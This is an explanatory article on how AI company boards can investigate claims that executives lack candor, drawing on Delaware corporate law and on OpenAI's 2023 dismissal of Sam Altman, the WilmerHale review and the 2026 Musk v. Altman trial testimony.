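# How AI Company Boards Should Investigate Allegations That Executives Lack Candor

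## What lack of candor means and what a board must do when it is alleged

A company's board of directors oversees the business and can appoint or replace the chief executive, but it relies almost entirely on information from executives. An executive lacks candor when they tell the board something false or misleading, or withhold something it needs to make decisions or oversee the company. Such allegations are hard to investigate because the accused executive usually controls the staff, the documents and the information that reaches the directors. They became a prominent issue in the AI industry on 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board.

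Much of the relevant law comes from Delaware, where OpenAI, Anthropic and a large share of big American companies are incorporated. Over decades, the state's Supreme Court and its Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes without a jury, have worked out what executives must tell directors and what directors must do when they hear that something is wrong.

### Why a board depends on its executives

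Court of Chancery judge Laster considered the duties of a McDonald's executive in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (January 2023). He relied on an estimate that boards meet roughly six to ten times a year, while senior officers deal with the company continuously. He concluded that officers must make a good-faith effort to gather timely information and get it to the board, since the board has no other practical way to monitor the business.

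Directors probably depend on executives for information even more at an AI company than at other companies. An outside auditor checks the accounts that directors see, but directors usually learn how a new model performed in safety tests, or whether staff skipped a review before release, from people who report to the chief executive. A misled board can still meet, vote and ask questions, but it bases those questions on the executive's misleading account of the company.

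Delaware law also permits directors to rely in good faith on what officers tell them. If an officer misleads directors who have no reason to doubt the officer, they will normally escape liability and the company will bear the harm. That protection weakens once someone gives the directors such a reason.

### Falsehoods, half-truths, omissions and mistakes

A plain false statement is the simplest case, because an investigator can check a specific answer to a specific question against the facts. *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (Laster, 2023), the March opinion on the company's directors, describes an example. In October 2019 the board learned that the chief executive, Stephen Easterbrook, was in a relationship with an employee, which company policy prohibited. The company's outside lawyers asked him whether there had been others, and he said no. A later investigation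 found sexual relationships with at least three more employees.

A half-truth misleads even though each word in it may be defensible. *Gantler v. Stephens* (Jacobs, 2009), a Delaware Supreme Court decision, concerned First Niles Financial, the parent company of an Ohio savings bank. Its directors told shareholders that they had rejected a merger offer "after careful deliberations". According to the complaint, they had voted it down four to one without any discussion. The court held that directors need not reveal everything, but that once they partly describe an event, they must give an accurate and full account of it. That rule governs statements to shareholders, but the same reasoning applies to an executive briefing a board. For example, an executive who says "the safety team reviewed the release" is telling a half-truth if the team objected and the executive leaves that out.

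*Gantler* also involves an alleged omission. In January 2005 the First Niles board told management to open the bank's records to two possible buyers. One of them, Cortland Bancorp, had said it would remove the existing directors. The chairman and chief executive, William Stephens, agreed to supply the documents but never did. The board learned of the problem only after Cortland withdrew on 10 February. No one had lied to the directors, but they had lost the chance to step in before the withdrawal. Omissions are harder to judge than false statements, because every executive leaves out almost everything that happens in a working week. Whether an omission counts as a lack of candor depends on how much the missing fact mattered to the directors.

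A board may not notice conflicting accounts until people compare notes. Suppose a chief executive tells each director that all the others support a plan. The claim sounds plausible to each of them, and they can detect the deception only by comparing what they were told. Inconsistency alone proves little, however. An executive can change his mind from one conversation to the next, and two people can leave the same meeting having heard what they hoped to hear. Inconsistent remarks to staff also differ from misleading the board, although they can be evidence of it if the directors were acting on one of the versions.

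An honest mistake is a false statement that the speaker believed. The inquiry therefore has to establish what the executive knew at the time and what they did after learning the truth. An executive who discovers the error and does not tell the board has committed an omission, even if the original statement was an honest mistake.

Outsiders can also read concealment into a badly written record. In December 2018, Easterbrook told a committee of the McDonald's board about a 2016 incident involving David Fairhurst, the head of human resources. The shareholders who later sued took a sentence in the minutes to mean that Easterbrook had already known of the incident and kept quiet. The sentence was unclear, but Laster rejected that reading because the context showed that an employee had reported the incident only in 2018, during the inquiry into a newer one.

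### What officers owe the board

Officers are fiduciaries, which means the law requires them to act loyally and carefully for the company's benefit. In *Gantler*, the Delaware Supreme Court explicitly held for the first time that officers owe the same fiduciary duties as directors. The court applied this to Stephens and to the bank's treasurer, Lawrence Safarek, who depended on Stephens's goodwill to keep his job. On the facts alleged, Jacobs found it reasonable to infer that Safarek had breached his duty of loyalty by helping to obstruct the sale. A subordinate who helps a chief executive withhold information from the board therefore also takes a legal risk.

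Some lawyers think the court put officers in the wrong category. In a commentary, the law firm Allen Matkins argues that officers, unlike directors, are agents of the company, so their duties come from agency law. The dispute changes little for the question of candor. An agent must pass on facts that he should know may affect his principal's decisions, and Laster treated that rule as binding on corporate officers. If anything, the agency view makes the duty to inform the board more direct.

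Laster's January ruling added a duty to report upward. Officers who see a warning sign within their own area must deal with it or tell someone more senior, up to the board. They generally have less responsibility outside their area, but an officer with credible information that the company is breaking the law cannot ignore it because another department is responsible. If a technology chief or general counsel believes that the chief executive is misleading the directors about a matter within their own responsibilities, telling the board may be part of their job, and reporting to the chief executive would hardly serve the rule's purpose.

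The leading case on materiality between directors, which bears on how much an officer must tell the board, is *City of Fort Myers General Employees' Pension Fund v. Haley*, a June 2020 decision of the Delaware Supreme Court. John Haley, chairman and chief executive of the consulting firm Towers Watson, led its negotiations for an $18 billion merger with Willis Group. Shareholders alleged that during the negotiations an investor in Willis showed him a proposal for far higher pay at the merged company, and that he never told his board. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case, reasoning in part that the directors already expected his pay to rise with the size of the business. The Supreme Court reversed because knowing that a raise was likely was not the same as knowing about this proposal.

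The majority treated information as material to directors when it is relevant and important enough to matter to them in making a careful decision. An undisclosed personal interest meets that test if a reasonable director would have regarded it as a significant fact in evaluating the deal. A plaintiff does not have to show that the board would have voted differently. Because materiality depends on the directors' view of what mattered, an executive would have difficulty defending himself by saying he thought the point was trivial.

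The test for shareholders is worded differently. A fact is material to them if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would see it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. Courts have applied that standard many times, but there is less guidance on what is material between directors because such cases seldom arise, as the Delaware law firm Morris James pointed out in discussing *Haley*. The *Haley* court split four to one and decided only that the claim could go forward, in a case about a personal financial interest in a merger. Applying its test to a withheld safety report, for example, is reasonable but goes beyond what the court decided. Delaware courts also speak of a broader underlying principle, an "unremitting obligation" to deal candidly with fellow directors. *Disclosure Regarding Director's Conflict During Merger Negotiations* (Harvard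 Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020) applied that phrase to *Haley*.

Personal liability is harder to establish than breach of good practice. An officer who hides a conflict of interest for his own benefit may have been disloyal, and the claims in *Haley* and *Gantler* went forward on that ground. An officer who merely fails to monitor or report is liable under Laster's January ruling only if he acted in bad faith, for example by consciously ignoring a warning sign. In *In re McDonald’s Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*, the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the claim against Fairhurst, the officer in that case, before trial because the shareholders had neither asked the board to sue him nor shown a good enough reason for not asking.

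### When the board must respond

The duty to respond grew out of a rule that let directors trust their subordinates. In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed this trust "until something occurs to put them on suspicion that something is wrong". A specific complaint from senior colleagues that the chief executive misleads the board seems to be such an event, because it casts doubt on the honesty the directors were relying on.

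Later decisions added a duty to look. In *Caremark* (1996), Chancellor William Allen held that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for bringing them accurate information. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted and tightened this standard in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors are liable if they set up no reporting system, or if they have one and consciously fail to monitor it. A plaintiff must show bad faith in either case. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), an example of the first failure, the court held that the complaint supported an inference that the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, had no board-level system for monitoring food safety, which the court called "essential and mission critical" to the company.

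For an AI developer, legal requirements on the safety of its models would be a natural counterpart to food safety at Blue Bell. *Marchand* applies less clearly to safety commitments that no law requires, since it concerned a company's central compliance risks. An executive's lack of candor can defeat even a well-designed reporting system, because reports can arrive on schedule with wrong information in them.

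Laster held that a director who sees evidence that the company is suffering or will suffer harm must respond. Courts call such warning signs "red flags", and the duty to respond applies even if they don't concern a mission-critical risk. When they do, it is easier for a court to infer bad faith from inaction. Directors who know of serious misconduct and dismiss it, or never investigate, may breach their duty.

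Directors have wide freedom in how they respond. In 2018 the McDonald's directors learned of coordinated harassment complaints, a strike in ten cities and misconduct by Fairhurst, the executive responsible for a respectful workplace. Over the following year they worked with management on new policies and training and hired outside consultants, but more complaints arrived. Laster dismissed the claim against the directors because they had made a good-faith effort, which did not have to succeed. A board that hears a credible allegation of lack of candor must therefore act on it, but Delaware law does not require a full investigation.

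### Why investigate when the board can simply dismiss

A board usually does not need to prove misconduct to dismiss a chief executive. Directors appoint and remove officers, subject to the bylaws and any contract. Whether there was "cause" mostly affects what the company must pay. Courts review the decision under the business judgment rule, a presumption that directors acted in good faith, on adequate information and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. Unless a plaintiff overcomes the presumption, a judge asks only whether the decision had some rational basis. Laster cited an earlier case in which the court deferred to directors who paid a departing chief executive $40 million when they could have paid nothing.

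Easterbrook's departure shows how little investigation the law may require, and how much a cursory one can cost. The board ordered an inquiry on 18 October 2019 and had the results eight days later. The outside lawyers interviewed only Easterbrook and the employee, and accepted his denial. They did not search his company email account or his devices. The directors then approved his dismissal without cause, with a package the company valued at $47.5 million, nearly all of it in shares and options.

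In July 2020 an employee reported another relationship, and the board investigated more thoroughly. The new inquiry found explicit photographs of three employees that Easterbrook had sent through his company email account. It also found that he had granted one of the women stock worth hundreds of thousands of dollars shortly after their first sexual encounter. The company sued him, alleging that he had lied to the first investigators and deleted evidence from his phone. In December 2021 he agreed to return or forfeit cash and stock worth $105 million.

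Laster thought the directors had probably judged poorly in 2019 when they decided they knew enough, but he found no breach for which they could be liable. He reasoned that gathering information takes time and money, and that how much to gather is itself a business decision. Even if the directors had been grossly negligent, the company's charter protected them from paying damages for carelessness.

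Boards have reason to act quickly, because a chief executive who stays in office during a long inquiry can influence witnesses, and uncertainty at the top can drive away staff and investors. But the 2019 inquiry left the board relying on Easterbrook's own account of his conduct, which a search of his email would very likely have contradicted. The board's legal right to dismiss him did not make up for the missing evidence.

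The first practical reason to investigate is therefore accuracy. Another is fairness to the executive, since colleagues may be mistaken or may be rivals, and a public accusation of dishonesty can end a career. The board also has to persuade employees, investors, commercial partners and sometimes the public. Directors who can say only that they have lost confidence in a chief executive may be within their legal rights and still fail to win the company's support.

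### What different inquiries can decide

The lightest form of inquiry is a director asking questions. After *Haley*, the law firm Pillsbury advised directors to question negotiators about conflicts of interest and not to rely on them to volunteer the facts. Direct questions can clear up a misunderstanding in an afternoon, and they make it harder for an executive to claim later that nobody asked. But they may also alert the executive before anyone has secured the documents. The board must still act on the answers.

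If an allegation is serious, the board can appoint a special committee, a small group of directors who handle the matter with help from outside lawyers. The board decides by resolution what the committee may examine and whether it may act or only recommend. The company can order its employees to cooperate and can search its own systems, but it cannot compel former employees or outsiders to talk unless a contract obliges them to. The committee can make findings about candor and propose discipline, but no court or regulator has to accept those findings.

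A special litigation committee (SLC) has a narrower job. A board usually forms one after a shareholder has brought a derivative suit, which is a lawsuit on the company's behalf, typically against its own directors or officers. The SLC investigates the claims and decides whether the company should pursue, settle or end them. If it asks a Delaware court to end the case, the judge reviews that request under the *Zapata* test. An SLC could conclude that an executive misled the board and still recommend dropping the suit because litigating it would cost more than the company would recover. An SLC's decision to end a case is therefore weak evidence that the executive was honest.

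Regulators have powers that boards lack, such as compelling testimony from people outside the company, but they decide only whether someone broke the laws they enforce. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Easterbrook had withheld information from the 2019 inquiry and broken federal securities law. In January 2023 it barred him for five years from serving as an officer or director of a public company and imposed a $400,000 penalty. It also faulted McDonald's for failing to tell shareholders that the board had used its discretion to call the dismissal "without cause", which let him keep stock awards he would otherwise have lost. Federal fraud rules also cover privately held AI companies when they sell shares. Even if a regulator found that nobody had broken those rules, the board would still have to decide whether it could trust its chief executive.

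When a company has a nonprofit parent, the state attorney general is a further overseer. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors must serve its stated purpose. It may control a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public benefit and the interests of people the business affects. OpenAI has this structure. An executive may then run the for-profit company while the directors most responsible for the mission sit on the parent's board, so a candid report to one board does not guarantee that the other is well informed. Shareholders of the for-profit company can bring derivative suits, and in Delaware those with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balancing duty, but members of the public who are meant to benefit cannot. At the nonprofit, the attorney general has much of the oversight role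 that shareholders have elsewhere, and can demand records and go to court if directors misuse charitable assets, which include the parent's stake in the company. Both Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it operates, have this kind of authority over it. The directors still decide who will be chief executive.

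## OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman and the review that followed

In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit parent used that power to dismiss Sam Altman, and four days later they agreed to take him back. Much of the public evidence about their reasons comes from a lawsuit on a different subject. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who left its board in 2018, sued the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, in 2024, alleging that they had abandoned OpenAI's charitable mission. The trial of *Musk v. Altman* opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026, and several of the people behind the dismissal testified.

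Opposing lawyers could challenge those witnesses, so their testimony is usually the best evidence of what each of them knew and did. But they were recalling events from at least about two years earlier. OpenAI issued its statements at the time of the events, but it was also trying to keep its staff and investors. Press reporting fills in some details, but nobody has cross-examined the people who supplied them.

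### The complaints and the memo

Six people sat on the nonprofit's board that autumn. Three worked for the company: Altman, board chair Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. When it announced the dismissal, OpenAI (2023) described the other three as independent directors who held no equity in the company. They were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Removing Altman required a majority, so the independent directors needed at least one insider's vote.

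Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. In his deposition on 1 October 2025, he said he had been waiting until most of the directors were not "obviously friendly" with Altman, which happened only after several of them left the board in quick succession (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). Toner testified that one starting point for the dismissal was Sutskever's decision to confide his concerns, according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*.

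Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had similar concerns. In recorded testimony shown to jurors on 6 May 2026, she said that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She also said that he had undermined her as technology chief and had at times deceived her and others.

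The independent directors asked Sutskever for screenshots to support what he was telling them. In his deposition, he said the request had most likely come from D'Angelo, though it might have come from all three. He produced a 52-page memo, with most or all of the screenshots coming from Murati. On the first page, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. He wrote a similar memo about Brockman. Sutskever testified that he thought the board should dismiss Altman.

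The lawyers' questions made several of the memo's episodes public. One concerned GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023, and the DSB, which reviewed the safety of models before release. Sutskever alleged that Altman had lied to Murati about what another executive, Jason Kwon, thought about the review. Under questioning, he conceded that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had supported or opposed doing so. Altman had also allegedly told Sutskever and a fellow researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Sutskever further alleged that Altman had subtly retaliated against Murati after she gave him critical feedback. An older complaint was that Altman had neither accepted nor rejected Dario Amodei's demands to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Amodei later left and co-founded Anthropic,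 a competitor.

Most of these episodes concern what Altman told other executives rather than the board, and Sutskever knew about many of them only second-hand. They could still have given the directors reason to question what Altman was telling them.

A better-known allegation that Altman misled a director concerns Toner. In October 2023 she published an article that criticized OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever testified that he had thought this was close to obviously inappropriate for a director. He had discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point he had supported the idea. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people, reported that some directors compared their conversations with Altman and concluded that he had given one of them the false impression that another wanted Toner to go. If the report is right, Altman misled a director about a colleague's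 view of who should sit on the board that supervised him. Toner would also have had a personal grievance when she voted, which an investigator would have to take into account.

Altman did not get a copy of the memo. Sutskever testified that he sent it only to the three independent directors, by disappearing email, because he feared Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear" if he learned of them. This secrecy meant that the directors heard the accusations without Altman's answer.

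### The dismissal and the revolt

On Friday 17 November 2023, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner voted to remove Altman as chief executive and as a director. Gerut (2024) reported in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* that they dismissed him during a virtual meeting and that Brockman had not known what they were planning. OpenAI publicly attributed the decision to a "deliberative review process". The directors had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered their work. They gave no example of anything he had said or withheld.

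Sutskever was less complimentary about that process in his deposition. He called it rushed, and he blamed the directors' inexperience in board matters.

The board made Murati interim chief executive. It removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay as an executive, and he resigned the same day. SiliconANGLE (2023), citing The Information, reported that three more people had left: Pachocki, the director of research; Aleksander Madry, who led a team evaluating potential risks from AI; and Szymon Sidor, a researcher who had been there for seven years.

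The directors then met the executive team. Sutskever recalled in his deposition that the executives said OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He said Toner replied that OpenAI's destruction would be consistent with the mission, though he could not recall her exact words. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he did not think these were extreme enough. Her answer fits the duty of a nonprofit's directors, but it was unlikely to reassure people who worked for the business.

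According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that she and other directors were hearing reports of phone calls in which Altman and Brockman told employees there had been "an evil coup". The directors were losing the argument inside the company and had published nothing that would help their case.

The directors also lost the support of Murati, who had supplied most of the screenshots. She testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification because she feared that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", as Khaleej Times reported. But Sutskever testified that he and Murati had talked about removing Altman "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Both accounts could be true. She may have talked about the idea without favoring it,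 or changed her mind when she saw the effects.

Over the same weekend, the directors discussed merging with Anthropic. Sutskever said in his deposition that the merger would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI, and that he did not know which side had proposed it. He was very unhappy about it, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

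Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, prepared to hire the people who were leaving. Good Morning America reported that Microsoft announced it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, and that nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 800 employees signed a letter calling for the board to resign and for Altman to return. Microsoft's role in Altman's return is disputed. A lawyer for Musk said that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had been instrumental in reinstating Altman and choosing the new board. Nadella denied demanding Altman's return and testified that Microsoft had sought clarity from the directors while making contingency plans, according to *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026).

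Sutskever also signed the employees' letter. Ortutay and O'Brien reported that he testified he signed it to try to keep the company from being destroyed. He had not expected staff to feel strongly about the dismissal either way.

The revolt showed that the board could not run the company without Altman, at least not after replacing him the way it did, but it is weak evidence that he had been candid. Sutskever had shown the finished memo to nobody at OpenAI, except possibly Murati, before he sent it to the directors, and the directors had not publicly explained their decision. Most of the people who signed the letter therefore had little basis for judging the accusation.

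On 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Altman testified that one of his key conditions for returning was replacing the old board with one that was "stable" and "would work with me". The new board's first members were Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, who became chair; Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only member of the old board to stay. Fortune (2023) described the new board as more favorable to Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and Altman did not immediately regain his seat.

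### How the WilmerHale review came about

The settlement included an investigation. Ronan Farrow, who investigated the episode for *The New Yorker*, said in the interview *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* that the departing directors had demanded it as a condition of leaving. Taylor and Summers later wrote in *The Economist* that their first step was to commission an external review. The two accounts are compatible because the old directors could have insisted on a review that the new ones then had to set up. The people who had accused Altman therefore wanted outsiders to examine the evidence, but they had no say in the investigation after they left.

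After Altman returned, OpenAI published messages to staff in which he wrote that Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo would oversee an independent review. Taylor promised an "independent committee" of the board. By 8 December the committee consisted only of Taylor and Summers. OpenAI did not say why D'Angelo was not on it, but he would have been investigating his own decision, since he had voted for the dismissal and had probably asked for the memo.

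Taylor and Summers had not taken part in the dismissal. They wrote that the former board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve. But Altman had made a new board a condition of his return, and in his message to staff he thanked both men for their help during the crisis. Taylor and Summers owed their seats to an agreement that both Altman and the old directors had to accept. Sutskever, who had more reason than most to be suspicious, testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence, but said he had been too far removed from the review to judge its integrity.

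The committee interviewed several law firms and chose Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale to review the events around Altman's dismissal and the removal of Altman and Brockman from the board. According to the summary that OpenAI released in March 2024, the lawyers also looked at management and governance issues that people had brought to the 2023 board, and at others that they identified themselves. They reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors, executives and the former board's advisers. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley were among the people they heard from. OpenAI said that "many" employees had cooperated, but it didn't say how many the lawyers had approached or how many had declined.

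The review took three months, and Altman ran the company throughout. It was substantial compared with the first McDonald's inquiry into Easterbrook. The volume of documents is some evidence of the effort involved, but it doesn't show which questions the lawyers asked or how they resolved conflicting accounts.

### What the review found

OpenAI announced the results on 8 March 2024 and published a summary but no full report. According to OpenAI, WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust between the 2023 board and Altman led to his dismissal. The directors had believed that removing him would ease internal management problems, and they had not foreseen that it would destabilize the company. They did not dismiss him over concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners.

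WilmerHale criticized the board for acting on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman an opportunity to address its concerns. The firm nevertheless concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion to dismiss him, and also that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

Taylor also told reporters that the review had concluded that the board "acted in good faith", according to OODA Loop (2024). Those words do not appear in the published summary, but they are consistent with its account of what the directors believed.

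The summary is hard to interpret on the central accusation. WilmerHale concluded that the board's announcement of 17 November, which described Altman as "not consistently candid", "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". This confirms that the directors gave their real reasons, but not that those reasons were correct. OpenAI published no finding on whether Altman had misled the board, on which occasions, or whether he had meant to. Gerut noted at the time that the company had not explained where the loss of trust came from. She also took the summary to mean that the board should not have fired him, but a finding that his conduct did not require dismissal does not mean that dismissal was unreasonable.

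Some commentators took the passage about product safety as a rejection of the former directors' case. Taylor and Summers later cited it to reject the idea that a safety concern had made it necessary to replace Altman. The passage is weaker evidence against an allegation about candor. If an executive falsely tells colleagues that a model does not need a safety review, directors may decide that they can no longer trust him even if they think the model is safe. Sutskever's memo made an allegation of this kind about GPT-4 Turbo, although nobody has publicly shown that it was true.

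The special committee recommended that the board endorse the decision to rehire Altman and Brockman, and expressed full confidence in both. Taylor said the directors had unanimously concluded that the two men were the right leaders. Altman rejoined the board, and three new directors were appointed: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of Instacart. OpenAI also adopted new governance guidelines, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, added board committees and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors. The hotline would have given someone in Murati's position another way to raise concerns, though a complaint about the chief executive helps only if it reaches directors independent of him.

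### The former directors' reply

Soon after she left, Toner had rejected the popular explanation that the board wanted to slow down OpenAI's work. She wrote that the decision was about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company" (Fortune, 2023). Her account is consistent with what WilmerHale found about the pace of development, and it shows that she saw the problem as one of oversight months before the review ended.

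In a May 2024 article for The Economist, Toner and McCauley stood by the dismissal, accused Altman of working against the board's oversight, and wrote of a "toxic culture of lying", according to The Decoder. On a podcast that month, Toner said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 release from Twitter, and that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund. Both are alleged failures to inform the board, and they match the wording of the 2023 announcement more closely than most of the episodes from Sutskever's deposition do.

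Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine. They did not accept the former directors' claims, and they regretted that Toner was returning to matters they said the review had examined thoroughly. They pointed out that ChatGPT had begun as a research project built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. That is a fair argument about materiality, because few people at OpenAI could have known how important the release would become, but it does not contradict Toner's statement that nobody told the board.

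Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reported that they also wrote that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" in six months of nearly daily contact. Directors can reasonably consider such experience when deciding whether to keep a chief executive, but it is much weaker evidence about Altman's conduct before his dismissal. He was dealing with new directors shortly after losing his job over an accusation of dishonesty, and for about half of those six months he knew that lawyers were examining his conduct.

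### The testimony of May 2026

The accusations became prominent again in April 2026, just before the trial, when Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in *The New Yorker* on memos that Sutskever, Amodei and others had compiled. The reporters described the contents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). The following month jurors heard from both sides of the 2023 dispute.

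Toner said on video that the directors had acted on "a pattern of behavior", not a single cause, involving Altman's honesty and candor and his resistance to oversight, as Ortutay and O'Brien reported. McCauley, whose recorded testimony jurors watched on 7 May, described "repeated crisis events" that she attributed to Altman's behavior. She said that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what he told them, and that they were hearing of a "toxic culture" in which other people copied his dishonesty, according to The Mendocino Voice. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board had voiced "extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released without any communication with the board. Her testimony supports Toner's account, although she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children.

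A pattern of incidents is a reasonable ground for losing trust in someone, since each incident may have an innocent explanation, but it becomes less likely that all of them do as they add up. The pattern is difficult for outsiders to assess because the strength of the case depends on the individual incidents, and the former directors have described few of them in enough detail to check.

Sutskever testified in person on 11 May. Reuters reported that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of Altman's dishonesty for the board, while Wang carried a report that put it at months. In his deposition, he had said only that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and that he collected the screenshots after the directors asked for them. The difference matters a little, because a year spent building a case would suggest he had reached his conclusion before he had most of the evidence.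 He stood by the memo's description of Altman's conduct. He also called the dismissal a "Hail Mary", meaning a desperate last attempt.

Musk's side also called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, as an expert on nonprofit governance. He testified that a board could not accept a chief executive who released a model without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none, even if the model turned out to be safe. He also called it unacceptable for a chief executive to fail to give the board complete and reliable information. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour. The questions he answered assumed the alleged facts, so his opinion, as The Mendocino Voice reported it, concerns how a board should respond to such conduct and is not evidence of whether Altman had engaged in it.

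Altman testified on 12 May. "I was not trying to deceive the Board," he said, and he expressed regret for what he called misunderstandings, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. He acknowledged "a breakdown of trust" and a big difference of opinion with the directors. Under cross-examination, he disagreed with the witnesses who had called him dishonest and would not concede that the board had fired him for lying. He called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Wang reported that he also described the events of 2023 as an "incredible betrayal".

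Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, tried to undermine Altman by citing his 2023 testimony to a US Senate committee. Altman had told the committee that he had no equity in OpenAI, without mentioning an indirect interest. He confirmed in court that he holds one through Y Combinator, the startup incubator he used to run, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. His answer to the senators was arguably a half-truth, but it cannot establish what he told his board.

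Altman denied intending to deceive, but he could still have left directors with a false picture through carelessness or by telling each person what seemed convenient at the time. Either way, the directors would have had a problem, though a less serious one if he was careless.

Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all worked closely with Altman, and all described him as dishonest or misleading. Their agreement is notable, but their accounts were not fully independent, because Sutskever had relied heavily on Murati and the other directors had relied partly on both. The personal interests of those involved also make the testimony harder to weigh. Murati and Sutskever have each founded an AI company since leaving OpenAI, though Sutskever also estimated his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, which gave him a strong financial reason not to damage it. Altman had his own position and reputation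 to protect.

### How the trial ended

On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, so they did not have to decide whom to believe. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that both of his claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, had expired under the statute of limitations. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict the same day and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

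Musk said he would appeal. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult, because when the time limit ran out was a question of fact and "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's answer.

The verdict therefore is not evidence either way about Altman's candor. Even a decision on the merits might have left that question open, because neither of Musk's claims required a finding that Altman had misled the directors who dismissed him. Jurors would have considered whether OpenAI's founders had misused Musk's donations and broken promises to him, as Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explained. Altman's honesty with the 2023 board came up mainly because it was relevant to his credibility as a witness and to how well the nonprofit had supervised him.

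## Starting the inquiry: which board acts, what it may examine, and the executive's role meanwhile

The 2023 board had a detailed written complaint and still dismissed Altman without a full inquiry. A board that wants to do better must decide within days who handles the matter, what the investigators should ask, and whether the executive keeps working in the meantime. It has to make these decisions before anyone knows whether the complaint is true.

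### The first days after a complaint

A complaint about a chief executive should go to a director who does not work for the company, because the usual recipients (the general counsel, the head of human resources and the compliance staff) normally answer to the chief executive. The board can name a director in advance, such as the lead independent director, and an outside lawyer to receive any complaint that also concerns that director. The recipient should keep the original complaint and record who made it, when, and exactly what they allege. Sutskever's memo arrived by disappearing email, so a director who did not save a copy could have had nothing to show an investigator.

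The recipient then quickly assesses how much inquiry the complaint deserves. The strongest complaints identify a particular statement to the board, come from someone with direct knowledge of the facts, and point to documents that could settle the matter. A pending decision makes a complaint more urgent. If the directors are about to approve a financing or a model release based on the executive's word, they may need to postpone the decision.

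Sutskever's memo was uneven by these standards. It contained screenshots, but one passage, about why Altman had left an earlier job, relied on Murati's account of a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever acknowledged in his deposition that he never checked it with Lightcap. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and he called secondhand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation". A board could sensibly apply the same rule, opening an inquiry on a senior colleague's secondhand complaint but not deciding it on that basis alone.

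The independent directors should then hire a law firm other than the company's regular one, which knows the business but depends on the chief executive's goodwill for future work. The engagement letter should say that the lawyers take instructions from the independent directors or the committee they form. Before anyone interviews the executive, the lawyers should arrange to secure the relevant email accounts, messages and devices. Otherwise, the executive may delete evidence the board needs to check the answers. McDonald's accused its former chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, of deleting evidence from his phone.

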